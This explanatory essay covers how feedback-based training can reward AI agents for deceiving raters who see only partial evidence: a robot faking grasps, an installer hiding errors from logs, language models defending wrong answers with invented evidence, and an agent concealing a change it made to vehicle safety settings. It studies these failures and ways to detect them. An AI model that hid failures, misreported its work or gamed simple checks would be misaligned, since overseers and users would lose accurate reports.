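A rater who cannot tell a real grasp from a false one judges both the same way, so the reward model learns to score them equally. The reinforcement learning algorithm then reinforces whichever behaviour gets that score more reliably. Suppose a successful grasp and a convincing imitation both score 10 points, and a failed attempt at either scores 0. If the robot manages a real grasp in 20% of attempts and an imitation in 90%, grasping averages 2 points and imitating averages 9. Training therefore strengthens the imitation, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

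The confusing clips in Q\*bert probably just left the agent with too little information. The gripper case is worse because the raters' mistake always favours the same behaviour, and training makes that behaviour more common.

More raters looking at the same image would make the same mistake, so a majority vote would not correct it. Continued labelling helped with the Atari agents of 2018, but it would not help here because the raters would keep approving the false grasp.

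A rater who understood the algorithm might suspect that the robot was exploiting the camera angle, but still could not judge depth. The rater could answer "can't tell", which would stop the false grasp from earning approval but would not teach the robot to grasp the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

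Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. The agent sees everything, but the rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a camera image or a log. Let $\tau$ be the full course of events and $G(\tau)$ its total reward. The rater considers what might have happened and gives each possibility a probability $B(\tau \mid o)$. The run then looks to the rater as if it were worth

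$$\hat G(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\,G(\tau).$$

The rater compares runs by these estimates, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited answers it learns how good each run looks to the rater and trains the agent to look as good as possible.

One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. After installing a graphics driver, it can skip a second package called CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant skipped it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors.

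These values are invented for illustration. A successful installation scores 6 points and skipping scores 0. A failed installation scores −4 if the log shows the errors and −6 if it doesn't, because the user then won't know that anything needs repair. Half of all installations succeed.

A trusting rater who sees no mention of CUDA puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25%, and so values the run at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5 points. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 90%, and so values the run at −5.4 points.

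| Average value of each choice | Install normally | Install and hide errors | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| As it looks to the trusting rater | 1 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
| As it looks to the suspicious rater | 1 | 0.3 | −5.4 |

An agent trained on the trusting rater's answers learns to hide errors, because a hidden failure looks less bad than a visible one. With these values, hiding errors looks best whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below two-thirds. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the task, and simulated agents switched behaviour exactly at that threshold.

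### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call this first failure deceptive inflation. The agent leads the rater to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, which makes the agent look better.

A rater who is too suspicious can cause a different failure. Suppose that only 10% of installations succeed, so that installing normally is worth −3 on average and the best choice is to skip CUDA. The suspicious rater values skipping at −5.4, because it looks like a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves all the errors visible. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent accepts a worse average outcome to correct the rater's low opinion of it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to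 discuss what to do next.

They prove that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the course of events completely determines what the rater sees. The reason is simple. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the value it appears to have. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its runs, counting other runs as zero, and $\bar E^-$ the corresponding average for underestimates. Then

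$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, raters must overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

### What the rater or the learner would have to know

In the software example, understanding the algorithm could help, because a rater who knows that training can reward hidden errors may become suspicious enough that hiding them no longer raises the agent's reward. But the same suspicion leads to overjustification when installations rarely succeed. The rater needs to know how often this agent hides failures, which they can't learn from a general understanding of reinforcement learning.

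Lang and colleagues show that a rater would not be misled if they knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly from both. They call this case unrealistic. Such a rater could work out the policy's average value without watching the agent.

Another approach is to give the learner an accurate model of what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings with a simulated rater. The standard method never found the best policy, while the method that used the model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the rater's answers did not contain enough information to identify the right reward.

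A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. The rater cannot tell the two cases apart, so the rater's answers determine only an average value for them. A learner could fit every answer perfectly and still assign far more value to success with the command than to success without it, and the agent would then keep using the command.

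Modelling a real rater's beliefs would be harder still, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to the reward.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A rater may have all the evidence but no time to examine it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. People judged written answers and computer programs rather than clips of behaviour, and they judged one at a time instead of comparing two.

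For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance platform. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They received a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements in both tasks.

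The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and choose between answers from two models.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |
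| All judgements that were wrong | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Each pair of figures shows the value before training, then after. The first row covers only questions the model got wrong both times, so it compares mistakes on the same questions. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people's judgements after training were less accurate than chance.

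The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The programming task shows how rewarding a model for passing a reasonable check can go wrong. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this checking, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in an existing collection. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The model learned to pass simple tests without writing correct programs more often.

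The result applies to raters who knew their tasks and could read a passage or a program. It also suggests that giving people more time to produce the training data may not be enough. The task-specific reward was based on judgements made with no time limit, yet the trained model still misled people who had three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results do not show how many mistakes people would have caught with an hour. The results also do not show how much of the model's misleading effect came from errors in people's judgements and how much from the reward model's imperfect imitation of those judgements.

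The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence consistent with deceptive inflation, with the raters' lack of time limiting what they could observe.

### Long records instead of short clips

Judging a language-model agent can involve both problems. Such an agent carries out a task by exchanging messages with a user and calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database or book a ride. The rater sees a record of the messages, the tool calls and the data the tools returned. The record may contain evidence of a mistake, but in a technical field that a rater would not read or would not understand.

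*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a vehicle with a diagnostic tool that is supposed to only read data. The returned data show that the alarm is armed, but also that the tool changed the sensitivity of the vehicle's collision-avoidance system. The agent tells the user that the vehicle appears secure and the alarm is armed. Someone who reads only the conversation would have no reason to object.

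Three studies from 2026 report how well people judge such records. In two of them, people compared records of the same task, so different starting points do not explain why they disagreed.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked people to compare records of customer-service agents for airlines, banks, shops and telephone companies. The agents in each pair had received different instructions about how well to perform on one criterion: friendliness, clear communication or solving the customer's problem. The raters did not see those instructions.

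*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that book rides for Chinese-speaking customers. In each pair, a panel of language models had judged that both agents completed the booking, and the rater decided which had done so more efficiently.

In ATBench, people labelled unsafe records by the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm, rather than comparing records.

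| Study | Who judged | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Three software engineers and three computer science researchers | Both full records, the criterion, the agent's tools and the company's policy | Two raters agreed on 67.6% of pairs on average |
| Han and colleagues | Two annotators from staff whose jobs include labelling data | Both full records, the task and its grading rubric | Agreed on 18 of 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls, and on 17 of 17 in a separate check where conversation length also differed |
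| Li and colleagues | Three graduate students who study agent safety | 50 full records and complete definitions of the labels | Matched the final label for risk source in 84.7% of cases, way of failing in 67.3% and harm in 84.7% |

### What these panels agreed about

The customer-service raters often disagreed, although all of them had developed language-model agents or used them to write software. All three members of a panel agreed on 51% of the pairs. They had to choose one record in every pair, so guessing would have produced unanimous agreement on 25%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The raters' doubts were partly justified, since alpha was 0.55 for the 41 pairs on which all three felt certain and 0.27 for the rest.

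Chang and colleagues also report a higher figure of 85%, but this is how often the majority of raters matched the intended quality difference, not how often raters agreed with each other. Software had filtered out doubtful pairs beforehand.

Before that filtering, the raters' majority judgement matched the intended difference in 90% of pairs for friendliness, 68% for solving the problem and 62% for clarity. Raters can see friendliness in the agent's tone, but to judge whether it solved the problem they may have to check its actions against a long policy. The instructions may also have changed the agents' tone more reliably than their results. An agent told to do badly can still solve the problem, so a mismatch does not prove that the raters were wrong.

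The ride-booking study also found less agreement about technical steps. Anyone who reads the conversation can see that repeated questions waste the customer's time, but an extra tool call could be a useless repetition or a sensible check of the travel time before booking. In the 22 held-out pairs that differed only in tool calls and had a clear winner, the preferred record had fewer calls in 11 and more in 11. The two annotators still agreed fairly well about these steps, and Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives p ≈ 0.06 for the difference between the two checks. Most of the study's other comparisons had only one rater, so they can't be used to measure agreement.

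The ATBench percentages compare each annotator with labels that the research team had already corrected, so they do not measure agreement between annotators. There were 8 possible labels for risk source, 14 for how the agent failed and 10 for harm. Recognising that something went wrong was apparently easier than explaining how. In a separate audit of all 1,000 records, five members of the research team changed only five "safe" or "unsafe" labels, but 165 of the more detailed ones. They were reviewing existing labels, however, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

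All the participants had relevant training or experience, detailed instructions and access to the full records, so none of these figures is evidence about lay raters, meaning people without training in labelling or in how such agents work. Lay raters could agree with one another more than these participants did, because people who all overlook the change to the collision-avoidance system could agree perfectly that the agent did well. A test of lay raters would therefore have to compare their answers with what the agent did, as well as with one another's answers.

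### Would it help to show raters the outcome?

Lay raters may not need to understand the record. They could instead look at the final state of the system, work through a fixed checklist or read the results of automatic tests. They would still be able to judge an outcome without knowing how to produce it. The white lines in OpenAI's grasping task are an example of extra evidence that worked.

The ride-booking study provides some support for this. One annotator decided whether 75 attempts had succeeded, with access to the task, the grading rubric, the full record and the final booking. These decisions matched those of the panel of language models in 90.7% of attempts, including all 30 by stronger agents and 38 of the 45 by weaker ones. However, the annotator was a trained member of staff, and the panel could also be wrong. Han and colleagues did not test people without the rubric or the final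 booking, so the study does not show how much either helped.

The final state may also leave out the difference that matters. In the software example, the rater can already tell from a log with no mention of CUDA that CUDA is not installed. A program that checked for CUDA would give the same result after a hidden failure as after a decision to skip the installation, so the rater needs a check for damage left by a failed installation. Similarly, a database can be in the same state after an agent correctly refuses a customer's request as after an agent does nothing. Chang and colleagues count a refusal as solving the problem if company policy forbids the request and the agent explains why. To recognise such a refusal, the rater needs the conversation and the policy as well as the database.

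Automatic checks may also fail to distinguish between two agents. In the finished customer-service data, a program that checked the results gave both records the same score in 84% of the 1,000 pairs. A rater who saw only that score would have to call most pairs a tie, even if one agent had treated the customer much better.

A checklist helps only if it covers the right facts. Asking whether the alarm is armed would not reveal the change to the collision-avoidance system, but listing every changed setting would. The checklist's designer has to anticipate such problems, and so needs the expertise that the rater would otherwise need. The 2017 instructions to contractors on how to judge each robot had much the same effect.

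An agent can also learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without behaving well. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code, and their tests gave accurate results, but the model had learned to pass simple tests like theirs. Designers can reduce this risk by varying the tests, keeping some out of training and adding new ones when they discover a failure. The evidence should also come from a source the agent can't influence. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's money and reports that the investments are growing when they are not.

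They also mention combining cheap ratings based on partial evidence with expensive ratings based on full evidence. In the software example, specialists could inspect some of the runs in which the log does not mention CUDA. The trusting rater values an uninspected hidden failure at −1.5 points, while a specialist who inspects one gives it its true value of −6. If the reward model averages these ratings, specialists would have to inspect more than 56% of hidden failures before hiding an error looked worse than showing it. They could inspect far fewer if the learner used only specialists' ratings for runs with missing evidence. Lay raters could still judge the runs whose logs show what happened.
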